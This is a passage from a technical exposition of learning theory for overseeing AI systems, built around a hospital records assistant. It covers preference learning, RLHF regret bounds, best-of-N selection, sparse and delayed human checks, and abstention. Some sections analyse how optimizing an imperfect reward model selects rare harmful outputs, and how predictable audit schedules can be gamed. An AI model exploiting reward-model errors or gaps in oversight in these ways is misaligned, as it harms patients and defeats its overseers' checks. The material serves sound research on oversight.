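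A Condorcet winner may not exist. Suppose three staff members rank three letters as follows, and one of them, chosen at random, judges each comparison:

| Staff member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each person is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle, so each answer loses to one of the others two thirds of the time.

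Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, proposed a substitute comparator, the von Neumann winner, which is a random mixture of options that wins at least half the time, on average, against any single option. In the example, the mixture picks each letter with probability one third. Against A, it wins two thirds of the time when it draws C, wins one third of the time when it draws B, and ties when it draws A. Counting a tie as half a win, this averages to one half. Such a mixture always exists because, if two players each choose a letter and the staff pick the winner, the game is symmetric, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem each player has a mixed strategy that does not lose on average.

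Another substitute is the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) gave algorithms with regret of order $K\log T$ against it. But Dudík and colleagues object that duplicates can change the Copeland winner. In the example, all three letters tie with one win each. If the hospital adds a second copy of B, A beats both copies and becomes the only Copeland winner, although nobody's preferences have changed. Copies don't affect the von Neumann winner, which matters when many candidate policies behave identically.

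The two competing learners still have sublinear regret when preferences form a cycle, so in the long run no fixed letter would have beaten their choices much more than half the time. This is a weak guarantee for the staff, because whichever letter the assistant sends, two of the three staff members would have preferred the same other letter.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most work on RLHF rules out cycles by assuming that each answer has a hidden reward $r$. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of choosing $y$ over $y'$ is

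$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)}+e^{r(y')}} = \sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

This model's predictions depend only on differences in reward. If the assistant fitted the model to the cycle above, it would give the three letters equal rewards and predict that the person is equally likely to choose either letter in any pair.

The curve $\sigma$ is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends, so choices between answers of very different quality reveal little about the size of the difference. The last column of the table shows how many comparisons of the same two answers it takes to estimate the difference in reward with a standard error of 0.1.

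| Difference in reward | Better answer chosen | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 400 |
| 2 | 88% | 950 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 2.2 million |

For large differences, the number is roughly $100e^x$, where $x$ is the difference. When the staff almost always agree, the assistant can learn the size of the difference only from the rare exceptions.

### When comparisons are almost as good as rewards

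Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, showed how to turn a learning algorithm that needs rewards into one that needs only comparisons. An interface sits between the algorithm and the staff:

1. The algorithm asks for the reward of a run.
2. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. If they nearly agree on how much better this run is than a fixed reference run, it returns that difference without asking anyone.
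3. Otherwise the staff compare the two runs many times. The interface converts the share of wins into a difference in reward and discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

The algorithm needs no more attempts at the task than it would with real rewards. The number of comparisons depends on how complex the reward is, and it does not grow with the number of attempts. For an MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions, where the staff compare single decisions, it is of order

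$$\frac{H^2S^2A^2}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the curve that links rewards to choices.

In the Bradley-Terry model, $\alpha$ can be tiny when rewards differ widely. If the staff compare single decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, no difference exceeds 1, and $1/\alpha^2$ is about 26. If they compare whole runs of ten such decisions, differences can reach 10, and $1/\alpha^2$ is about 485 million. Comparisons are therefore nearly as good as rewards only when the options are fairly close in value. Step 3 also requires independent answers, but one person asked the same question 100 times would probably give the same answer each time.

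Wang and colleagues also proved that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the curve is unknown, or if people always choose the better outcome. Suppose the assistant can either guarantee a middling outcome or take a gamble with equal chances of a perfect outcome, worth 1, and a terrible one, worth 0. The gamble is the better choice if the middling outcome is worth 0.4 and the worse choice if it is worth 0.6. A person who never errs ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases, so the assistant cannot tell which case it is in. Random errors help because people make them more often when outcomes are close in value.

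Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, bounded regret for an agent that runs two policies in each episode and learns only which run the person preferred. They assume that a run's score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. With $S$ states and $H$ steps per episode, an agent that knows how its actions change the state has regret of order $SHd\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors. For 100 states, ten steps, ten features and scores between $-1$ and 1, this bound guarantees nothing until about 25 million episodes, even if constants are ignored. They also gave a $\sqrt T$ bound for an agent that must learn what its actions do. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) presents the first algorithm for Markov decision processes with linear structure that combines sublinear regret with efficient computation, and it also accounts for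 the number of comparisons people have to make.

### Removing the exponential

The flat ends of the curve caused a problem for online RLHF, where the model keeps producing new answers for people to compare. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the problem to a step in the usual proofs. Those proofs bound the error in predicted choices, then divide by the slope of the curve to get a bound on the error in reward. If rewards span a range $R$, this step can multiply the bound by about $e^R$.

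Chen and colleagues argue that this reflects a real weakness in how many algorithms collect comparisons. These algorithms take one answer from the current model and the other from the starting model. Suppose the starting model's letters have reward 0, the current model's have 10 and the best possible letters have 11. Both the current and the best letters beat the starting model's more than 99.99 per cent of the time, so these comparisons hardly distinguish them. In a direct comparison, the best letters would beat the current ones 73 per cent of the time.

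Their algorithm therefore improves the opponent in stages. In each stage it trains a model to beat a fixed opponent, and that model becomes the opponent in the next stage. Even against a poor opponent, a stage produces a model whose reward exceeds the opponent's by a constant amount. After about $R$ stages, the opponent is good enough to keep comparisons on the steep part of the curve. The algorithm then uses on the order of $dR^7/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of features. This was the first bound for online RLHF under the Bradley-Terry model that does not grow exponentially with $R$. The main theorem assumes that choice probabilities are linear in known features, and an extension relaxes this assumption.

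The number of comparisons needed to reach a fixed accuracy grows with the square of the factor in the regret bound, so a factor of $e^R$ in regret becomes $e^{2R}$ in comparisons. The table shows only the dependence on $R$.

| Reward range $R$ | Exponential, $e^{2R}$ | Polynomial, $R^7$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22,000 | 78,000 |
| 10 | 490 million | 10 million |
| 20 | $2.4\times10^{17}$ | 1.3 billion |

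The practical gain was small. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter language model, with a reward model used in place of people, the new method's answers beat those of the starting model 92.4 per cent of the time. Two earlier methods achieved 91.8 and 91.3 per cent.

Chen and colleagues first bound preference regret, the shortfall in the probability of beating the opponent, and convert it to reward only at the end. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses preference regret as its measure of performance. This avoids the exponential, but preference regret barely distinguishes a bad answer from a much worse one. A letter that is worse than the best letter by 10 has almost the same preference regret against it as one that is worse by 20, because both nearly always lose.

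### Logarithmic regret with a penalty for change

Developers usually also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. They maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[R(a)] - \frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and the KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. A larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\eta R(a)}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. KL-regularized regret is the shortfall in this penalized objective compared with that policy.

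Regret of this kind can grow as slowly as $\log T$. The penalized objective is smooth around its maximum, so a small error in the estimated rewards lowers the objective by only about the square of the error. Errors shrink like $1/\sqrt t$ as comparisons accumulate, so the regret added in round $t$ falls like $1/t$ and the total grows like $\log T$. Without the penalty, the regret added in each round can be proportional to the error, and the total then grows like $\sqrt T$.

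Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that a greedy algorithm achieves this rate. It fits a reward function to all the comparisons so far and adopts the best policy for it, without any bonus for trying uncertain answers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no candidate policy changes the probability of any answer by a factor of more than $e^\eta$, so the model keeps producing every kind of answer often enough to learn about it. They also proved the same rate without assuming hidden rewards, so the result covers cyclic preferences. But the bound includes a factor of $e^\eta$. Over a million rounds, ignoring other factors, $e^\eta\ln T$ is smaller than $\sqrt T$ only if $\eta$ is below about 4.3.

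The comparator can also be a low standard. Suppose there are two letters with rewards 1 and 0, the starting model writes each half the time, and $\eta = 1$. The best penalized policy writes the better letter about 73 per cent of the time, so an assistant with zero KL-regularized regret would still send the worse letter about 269,000 times in a million.

### Separating learning from deliberate randomness

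In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods* (April 2026), Kang argues that KL-regularized regret combines two losses. One comes from not yet knowing which answer is best, and the other from a policy that still randomizes once the best answer is known. Kang isolates the first with temperature-zero regret, which evaluates only the answer with the highest current reward estimate.

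Kang proved that greedy updates have bounded total regret by this measure, however long they run. The result also covers online direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that, for almost every request, each candidate scores one answer above all others by a fixed margin. A candidate that ranks the wrong answer first then predicts people's choices worse than the true reward does, by at least a fixed amount. Since the model keeps sampling every kind of answer, the probability that such a candidate still fits the data best falls exponentially with the number of rounds. The sum of these probabilities over all rounds is therefore finite, which bounds the total regret.

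The constant can be enormous. Suppose rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, $\eta = 1$, and, on the starting model's answers, every candidate with a wrong favourite has an average log loss at least 0.01 higher than that of the true reward. Kang's bound on total regret is then more than 28 billion times the largest possible shortfall on one request. But in a simulation with six possible answers, the regret stopped growing after about 100 rounds, so the formula seems far too pessimistic for easy problems.

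The margin is a strong assumption for letters, which can often be worded in several nearly equally good ways. Kang suggests treating imperceptible differences as ties, but all other differences must still exceed a fixed margin. The result also applies only if the assistant sends its top-ranked letter. If it draws letters at random from the trained policy, some applicants still receive the worse ones.

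### A small average error can hide a large regret

Choosing the top-ranked answer is dangerous when the reward model is slightly wrong. Suppose the starting model's letters are of three kinds:

| Kind of letter | Share of letters | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mediocre | 89.99% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reveals a diagnosis | 0.01% | 0 | 1 |

The reward model is right about 9,999 letters in 10,000, and its mean squared error is 0.0001. But an assistant that always sends the letter with the highest score will always reveal a diagnosis. Its regret compared with sending good letters is 0.9 per request. The training data may well not expose the error, because 1,000 comparisons of the starting model's letters have only an 18 per cent chance of including a harmful letter.

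Developers often use a milder method called best-of-$N$, in which the model writes $N$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. For the letters above:

| Letters written ($N$) | Average true reward | Chance of revealing a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.89 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 0.00 | 99.995% |

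Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that this rise and fall can happen in general. They also proved a lower bound for every method that has only the starting model and an imperfect reward model. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared error on the starting model's answers, and let $C$ measure how rare the comparator's answers are under the starting model. If the comparator draws only from the best 1 per cent of answers, for example, $C$ is 100. For any $C$ of at least 16 that the starting model allows, there are cases in which the regret is at least

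$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon^2 = 0.0001$, the bound is 0.025 for $C = 100$ and 0.25 for $C = 10{,}000$. A small average error guarantees less when the answers the assistant is looking for are rarer. Huang and colleagues match this bound, up to a constant, with a method that penalizes answers for being rare under the starting model. The method's guarantee doesn't get worse as $N$ grows.

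Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object that squared error is an odd measure for a reward model trained on comparisons. They instead measure how often the reward model picks the wrong winner, and judge the selected answers by their win rate against the starting model. By these measures, best-of-$N$ is optimal if developers choose $N$ well, but it fails when $N$ is too large. In the example, the reward model picks the wrong winner in only 0.02 per cent of pairs, yet the letter it ranks highest loses to every other kind. Sriraman and Block also show that a reward model that rarely picks the wrong winner does not guarantee small regret in true reward. In a win rate, a letter that reveals a diagnosis counts as one lost comparison, the same as a letter with a clumsy sentence.

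A strong enough KL penalty limits the damage. With $\eta = 10$, the best penalized policy for the faulty reward model reveals a diagnosis in about 0.23 per cent of letters, compared with 0.01 per cent for the starting model. With a weaker penalty, $\eta = 100$, it does so in 96 per cent of letters.

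## When corrections are few or late

Most of the guarantees so far assume that an overseer responds in every round, immediately after the assistant acts. If hospital staff had to judge a million requests this way, the assistant would save them little work. A hospital is more likely to review a sample of decisions, and some of its judgments will arrive days or months late.

### Checking a random sample

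In label-efficient prediction, a problem proposed by Helmbold and Panizza, the learner sees the right answer only when it asks for it, and it can ask only a limited number of times. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, determined how fast the best possible regret grows. The method is a small change to Hedge. Let $m$ be the number of answers the staff can afford to give, and let $p = m/T$. In each round:

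1. Choose a rule and follow it, as in Hedge.
2. With probability $p$, ask the overseer for the right answer.
3. If there is an answer, divide every rule's loss by $p$ and update the weights as usual. If not, leave them alone.

With 10,000 checks in a million rounds, the probability $p$ of checking a round is 1/100, so each mistake the staff catch counts as 100 to make up for the ones they don't see. A rule with loss $\ell$ gets an estimated loss of $\ell/p$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise, which averages to $\ell$.

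The proof for Hedge carries over, with estimated losses in place of true ones. Estimated losses can be as large as $1/p$, so the correction in that proof rises from $\eta^2/8$ to $\eta^2/(8p^2)$. But it applies only in checked rounds, so it averages $\eta^2/(8p)$ per round. Averaging over the random checks turns estimated losses into true ones, and dividing by $\eta$ gives

$$\text{Regret}_T \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8p}, \qquad\text{and with the best }\eta,\qquad \text{Regret}_T \le T\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2m}}.$$

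For the records assistant, this bound is about 18,600. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use a looser correction and get $T\sqrt{2\ln N/m}$, which is twice as large, at about 37,200. When the staff check every request, the tighter form gives the earlier figure of 1,862, so checking one request in a hundred multiplies the regret bound by ten.

Dividing by $T$ shows that the average regret depends only on $m$. Ten thousand checks limit the excess error rate to about 1.9 per cent whether the assistant decides a million requests or a billion. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the country's population.

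The checks have to be unpredictable. If the staff reviewed every hundredth request, people who knew the schedule could send their doubtful requests in between. The bound applies only to the expected regret. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's theorem limits the actual regret to about 268,000 with 99 per cent probability, though much of the increase comes from loose constants in the proof.

They also proved a lower bound, using only two rules, "approve everything" and "refuse everything". The right answers come from a coin that favours one of the two by a tiny margin, landing that way with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon = 1/(4\sqrt m)$. After $m$ answers, the learner still has at least a 28 per cent chance of backing the wrong side, which costs $2\varepsilon$ per round on average. The regret is therefore at least

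$$T\times 2\varepsilon\times 0.28 = 0.14\,\frac{T}{\sqrt m},$$

or 1,400 for the hospital. A version for $N$ rules has the same form as the upper bound, $T\sqrt{\log_2 N/m}$, but with a constant of only 0.038. For 1,024 rules that comes to about 1,200, which is weaker than the bound for two rules. So the upper and lower bounds grow at the same rate, but for this assistant they are still a factor of 13 apart, or 27 with the published constant.

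Random checks add far fewer mistakes if one rule fits every answer. Halving makes at most ten mistakes that the staff catch. They catch each mistake with probability 1/100, so the expected total is at most 1,000 mistakes.

### Choosing which cases to check

The assistant needs fewer checks when it can tell which ones would be informative and request those. Suppose one of the 1,024 rules is exactly right and each request raises one of the ten policy questions. The assistant can ask for a check the first time each question comes up. It then makes at most ten mistakes with ten checks, whereas 10,000 random checks allow an expected 1,000 mistakes.

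When no rule is perfect, the assistant can't stop asking so soon. In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) make the chance of a check depend on how evenly the weighted rules are divided. A check is less likely when rules with 99 per cent of the weight recommend a refusal, because the overseer's answer will probably change little. In the worst case, their algorithm still asks often enough to keep the best possible regret. If one rule is clearly better than the rest, the number of checks over $T$ rounds grows only as about $\sqrt T/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is that rule's lead in accuracy. With a lead of ten percentage points, that is about 100,000 checks in a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. In their simulation with 225 rules and 50,000 rounds, the algorithm asked for far fewer answers than one per round,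 and its regret was only slightly higher than with every answer.

The cases that need the most labels are those where the staff are almost evenly split. It takes thousands of answers to find out whether 51 or 49 per cent of them would approve, and the result hardly matters. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, lets the learner decline to decide such cases, for a penalty slightly smaller than that of a random guess. The number of labels it needs then falls exponentially, even without the usual assumption that near-ties are rare.

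### Asking before acting

An answer that arrives before the decision can prevent a mistake as well as teach the assistant something. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that may ask up to $q$ times for the best action before it acts. The paper's example is a platform that sends a few posts to human reviewers and leaves the rest to software.

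Suppose first that the assistant asks in $q$ randomly chosen rounds and also sees the right answer to every request afterwards. It makes no mistakes in the rounds where it asks, so its expected loss is $1-q/T$ times the loss of Hedge alone. If the best rule has loss $L^*$, Hedge alone loses at most

$$\frac{L^* + (\ln N)/\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

Setting $\eta = q/T$ makes the two factors cancel, so the total loss is at most $L^* + (T\ln N)/q$. With 10,000 questions, the regret is at most about 693. The comparator gets no help, so it still makes mistakes in the rounds where the assistant asks. This allows a higher learning rate, which makes the assistant abandon bad rules sooner.

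If the overseer answers only the questions asked in advance, the regret is at most

$$2\min\left\{T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{q}},\ \frac{T^2\ln N}{q^2}\right\}.$$

The second term starts to help when $q$ is around $T^{2/3}$, which is 10,000 for the hospital, or about 15,000 with the logarithm. Beyond that point the bound falls quickly. The table uses the published constants.

| Answers from the staff | Limit on expected regret |
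|---|---|
| To all 1,000,000 requests, afterwards | 1,862 |
| To 10,000 random requests, afterwards | 37,200 |
| To 100,000 random requests, afterwards | 11,800 |
| To 100,000 random requests, in advance | 1,386 |
| To all requests afterwards, and 10,000 of them in advance as well | 693 |

A hundred thousand answers in advance thus guarantee more than a million after the fact. Russo and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can beat these rates in $T$ and $q$. (Asking first is more important still when a mistake cannot be undone, and the limits on asking are then different.)

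Advice that is wrong in a predictable way can still be useful. Suppose the assistant must estimate a quantity that it later observes, such as how many days a search for old files will take. Its own estimates have an average squared error of 3. A clerk's estimates are always exactly two days too high, so their squared error is 4, and consulting the clerk adds a penalty of 1. If the assistant uses the clerk's estimates unchanged, its total loss is 5, which is worse than the 3 it gets on its own. If it subtracts two days from them, the error disappears and only the penalty of 1 remains.

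An assistant that has not yet learned this correction will get poor results from the clerk's advice and may stop asking, so it never gets the data it needs to learn the correction. The algorithm in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by allowing for the unfinished correction when it decides whether to request an answer. Its regret against an oracle that knows when to request an answer and how to correct it is of order $\sqrt T\log T$, provided that errors are bounded and that fixed linear models describe the best corrections and the remaining risks. On four test streams, the method had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used expert answers unchanged. But the learner sees the true outcome in every round, whether or not it requested advice, so the method does not help where a reviewer's answer is the only evidence of what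 was right.

### When only some decisions bring an answer

Applicants appeal against refusals, but patients may never learn that someone released their files. Theorists call this kind of problem apple tasting, because biting an apple is the only way to find out whether it is good.

Suppose the staff review every refusal and no release, and one of the 1,024 rules fits every answer. Halving can then repeat a wrong release forever. It is safer to refuse whenever any surviving rule calls for refusal. The assistant then never makes a wrong release, because the right rule is always among the survivors, and every wrong refusal eliminates at least one rule. If each request raises one of the ten policy questions, the assistant makes at most ten wrong refusals.

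If the staff reviewed releases instead, the same method would have to release a file whenever any surviving rule allowed it, and all ten mistakes could be wrong releases. A hospital that can review only one kind of decision should therefore review refusals, as long as a wrong refusal does less harm than a wrong release.

One-sided feedback leads to many more mistakes for some classes of rules. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 records is confidential, and applicants ask for each record 1,000 times in a row before moving on to the next. If the staff review every decision, the assistant can release every record until they flag a mistake, then refuse that record, so it makes only one mistake. If they review only refusals, the assistant has to refuse a record to learn whether it is confidential. Testing every record can lead to 999 wrong refusals, while never testing the confidential one leads to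 1,000 wrong releases. Either way, the assistant makes about $\sqrt T$ mistakes over the $T = 1{,}000{,}000$ requests.

### Trading mistakes for abstentions

The assistant could also pass doubtful requests to the staff. This can make guarantees possible for classes of rules that have no mistake bound, such as cutoffs on a sensitivity score of unlimited precision.

*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) works out how far a learner can reduce both mistakes and abstentions when an adversary adds requests to the stream. Ordinary requests come independently from a fixed distribution, the adversary inserts as many others as it likes, and the learner isn't told which are which. Some rule fits all the answers. Mistakes count on every request, but abstentions count only on ordinary ones.

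Their method is easiest to follow for cutoffs when the distribution of ordinary requests is known. Let $g$ be the probability that an ordinary request falls in the gap where the cutoff may still lie, and define a potential $\Phi = 1+\beta g$, with $\beta$ chosen in advance. A request inside the gap splits it in two, and the right answer decides which part survives. Calculate the potential of each part:

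- If either is at most $\tfrac34\Phi$, predict the answer that would leave the larger one. A mistake then reduces the potential to at most three quarters of its value.
- If both exceed $\tfrac34\Phi$, abstain.

The potential starts at no more than $1+\beta$ and never falls below 1, so there are at most $\ln(1+\beta)/\ln(4/3)$ mistakes. When the assistant abstains, adding the two potentials gives $2+\beta g > \tfrac32(1+\beta g)$, so $g < 1/\beta$. An ordinary request would rarely land in such a small gap, so one that does is probably the adversary's. With $\beta = 1{,}000{,}000$, the assistant makes at most 48 mistakes and, on average, abstains needlessly on at most one ordinary request in a million. For a general class of VC dimension $d$, the limits are $48d$ mistakes and two needless abstentions.

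Not knowing the distribution makes both totals much larger. If the adversary fixes its requests in advance, the learner can choose any $\alpha$ from 0 up to but not including 1, and achieve

$$O(T^{\alpha}) \text{ mistakes} \qquad\text{and}\qquad O(d\,T^{1-\alpha}) \text{ needless abstentions}.$$

For cutoffs and a million requests, that could mean 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 needless abstentions, or 100 and 10,000, ignoring constants. Blanchard and colleagues proved that for some classes no learner can do better. They also obtained essentially the same result for a learner that never finds out how the staff decided the requests it passed on.

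*Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) drops the assumption that some rule fits every answer. When the rules are cutoffs, its method uses a version of Hedge to choose among pairs of them. It approves scores below the lower cutoff, refuses scores above the higher one and abstains in between. Excess mistakes and needless abstentions can both be of order $T^{2/3}$, or about 10,000 each for the hospital, ignoring constants and logarithms. The method also covers adversaries that react to the learner's actions.

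In all these results, the adversary can still use up the staff's time. If it sends 500,000 strange requests, the assistant may leave all of them to the staff without any penalty in the theorem.

### Outputs too long for a person to check

Staff may be able to judge ten pages of a report reliably but not a hundred. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, ask when feedback on short pieces is enough to train a system that produces long ones. They split the system into a high-level policy that decides what each section should achieve and low-level policies that write the sections.

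A section can be excellent in itself and still make it impossible to continue the report well. Yan and Lipton therefore add a bonus for reaching the section's goal. The bonus is at least twice the largest possible reward for the whole report, so no gain in style can make up for missing the goal. With scores for individual sections, the regret of the whole system is at most the sum of the regrets on the separate writing tasks plus a term of order $\sqrt K$, where $K$ is the number of reports. Errors therefore add up across sections instead of multiplying, and nobody has to score a complete report.

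Comparisons are less informative. Choosing between drafts of the same section doesn't necessarily show which outline is better, so the staff may have to compare outlines as well.

The guarantee assumes that every goal can certainly be achieved, and the comparator is the best report that follows the kind of outline the designers supplied. If they supply several kinds, a bandit algorithm can learn which to use. The guarantee also makes the stronger assumption that a report's quality is the sum of rewards for its parts, and that a reviewer can judge each part correctly. For example, two sections may each be harmless but together identify a patient, and a reviewer who reads only one would not notice.

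### The cost of a fixed delay

Now suppose the staff answer every request, but each answer arrives only after the assistant has decided the next $k$ requests. Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002) found the best method for this problem, and *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) extended it to variable delays and other kinds of feedback.

The method runs $k+1$ separate copies of Hedge, which take turns. By the time a copy's turn comes round again, the answer to its previous request has arrived, so no copy ever experiences a delay. Each one handles $T/(k+1)$ requests and has regret of at most $\sqrt{T\ln N/(2(k+1))}$ against the best rule for its own share. A single rule for the whole period cannot do better than a separate best rule for each share, so the total regret is at most

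$$(k+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2(k+1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\,T\ln N}{2}}.$$

For $k = 1{,}000$, this is about 58,900, or 5.9 per cent of all requests. The low-stakes formula, which grows with $k$ instead of $\sqrt k$, gave no guarantee at this delay.

Against an adversary, nothing does much better than interleaving, even though each copy learns from only one answer in 1,001. The adversary can divide the requests into blocks of $k+1$ and keep the rules' losses the same throughout each block. No answer from a block arrives until the block is over, so the learner is in effect playing about 1,000 rounds, each worth 1,001 requests. If the rules answer by independent coin tosses, as in the earlier lower bound for Hedge, the luckiest of the 1,024 beats the learner by about 51,000 on average.

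Delay weakens mistake bounds more, because they grow in proportion to it. If one rule fits every answer, $k+1$ copies of halving make at most $10(k+1)$ mistakes. For $k = 1{,}000$, the limit rises from 10 mistakes to 10,010. An adversary can force all 10,010 by raising each policy question 1,001 times in a row, because every copy gives the same wrong answer the first time it sees a question. A learner that alternated between approving and refusing while it waited for the first answer would make about half as many mistakes on this sequence, but no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than that.

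With variable delays, the method uses any copy that isn't waiting for an answer and creates a new one if all are waiting. The number of copies is one more than the largest number of answers outstanding at once. If a single appeal takes all year and the staff settle everything else immediately, two copies are enough, and the regret is at most about 2,630. This argument requires that delays not depend on what the assistant does. In a hospital they often would depend on it, since a wrong refusal leads to an appeal within days, while a leak may take years to surface.

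### Random cases and long episodes

Delay increases regret far less if the cases come independently from a fixed distribution. In round $t$, a delayed learner has seen the answers that an undelayed one would have had in round $t-k$. The cases in both rounds come from the same distribution, so the delayed learner's expected excess loss in round $t$ equals the undelayed learner's in round $t-k$. Even if the delayed learner loses all of the first $k$ rounds, the delay adds at most $k$ to the regret instead of multiplying it.

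Joulani and colleagues proved a similar result for bandit feedback. Their method queues each option's results and feeds them to an ordinary bandit algorithm as if there had been no delay. For each option, the delay increases the regret bound by the option's average shortfall multiplied by the largest number of its results outstanding at once.

The table assumes that a million requests arrive evenly over a year.

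| Delay | Requests decided meanwhile | One rule fits every answer: mistakes | Adversarial cases: regret | Random cases: regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 1,862 | 1,862 |
| 5 minutes | 10 | 110 | 6,170 | 1,872 |
| 9 hours | 1,000 | 10,010 | 58,900 | 2,862 |
| A day | 2,740 | 27,410 | 97,500 | 4,600 |
| A week | 19,200 | 192,010 | 258,000 | 21,100 |

Real requests probably fall between the last two columns. The adversarial figure is realistic mainly when the right answers change about as fast as corrections arrive. If a hospital reverses its policy once a year, the system will wrongly decide roughly as many of the affected requests as arrive during one correction delay.

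Similar results hold when actions affect later states. Let $K$ be the number of episodes and $D$ the total delay, which is the sum of how many episodes late each answer arrives. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) proves regret of order $\sqrt{K+D}$ for a learner that eventually sees the cost of every action. For a learner that sees only the costs of its own actions, it proves regret of order $(K+D)^{2/3}$, which *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback* (Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2022) improves to $\sqrt{K+D}$. With a constant delay of $k$ episodes, $D$ is about $kK$, so the improved bound grows as $\sqrt{kK}$, the same pattern as the earlier $\sqrt{kT}$.

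For 100,000 applicants with ten requests each, and costs that arrive 100 applicants late, $\sqrt{K+D}$ is about 3,200, compared with 316 without delay. But the full bounds also depend on the horizon $H$ and on the numbers of states $S$ and actions $A$. Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, proved a bound of order

$$H^{5/2}\sqrt{SAK} + H^3\sqrt D,$$

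the first to match the lower bound, $H\sqrt{SAK}+H\sqrt D$, in everything except $H$. Their algorithm creates extra delays on purpose. To find out how often the policy from one episode would visit each state, it waits for later episodes and randomly discards some of them, so that the rest can serve as fresh runs of the earlier policy. It continues to update the policy in the meantime. The waiting adds no more to the regret than the estimation errors do.

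The improvement wouldn't help this hospital. With 100 states and two actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is over four million, but the assistant can't lose more than one million. The 2022 bound, as Kulkarni and colleagues restate it, is about 566,000, and the lower bound is about 76,000. The new bound can be smaller than the 2022 bound only if there are more than $H^3 = 1{,}000$ states.

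### Answers that never come, and substitutes for them

A few missing answers do little harm, because the assistant can ignore those rounds and each adds at most 1 to the regret. If most answers are missing, it matters which ones. When every answer has the same known chance of arriving, this is the same as random checks, and the assistant can correct for the missing answers by dividing each observed loss by that chance. But if the chance depends on the decision or on the applicant, the answers that arrive are a biased sample, and collecting more of them doesn't remove the bias.

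If all the answers arrive after a period ends, nothing guarantees low regret for that period. If the only rules are "approve everything" and "refuse everything", an adversary can make one of them right every time while the assistant, which has learned nothing, errs at least half the time on average. How much the answers help in the next period depends almost entirely on how stable the work is. An assistant audited only at the end of each year in effect plays one round a year. Against an adversary, its average excess error after $n$ years is at most $\sqrt{\ln N/(2n)}$, which is still 37 per cent after 25 years. If the requests come from a fixed distribution, a single year's answers are enough to choose a rule within about half a percentage point of the best, with 95 per cent probability.

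A hospital that can't wait years for harm to appear might use a proxy, such as complaints within a week. For the proof for random checks to apply to this proxy, its average score for each rule, given everything that has happened so far, must equal the rule's true loss or differ from it by the same amount for every rule. The scores must also stay within a known range. If the average score can be wrong by up to $b$ in each round, the regret can grow by $2bT$. An error of one percentage point can add 20,000 to the regret over a million requests, however much proxy data the assistant collects.

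Raw complaints fail this test. Suppose 80 per cent of wrong refusals lead to a complaint but only 20 per cent of wrong releases do. A wrong release then counts, on average, a quarter as much as a wrong refusal. The designers can correct for this by dividing the number of complaints of each type by its reporting rate, provided they know both rates and each rate is the same for all kinds of request. They cannot do this for releases that patients never discover, because the reporting rate is zero.

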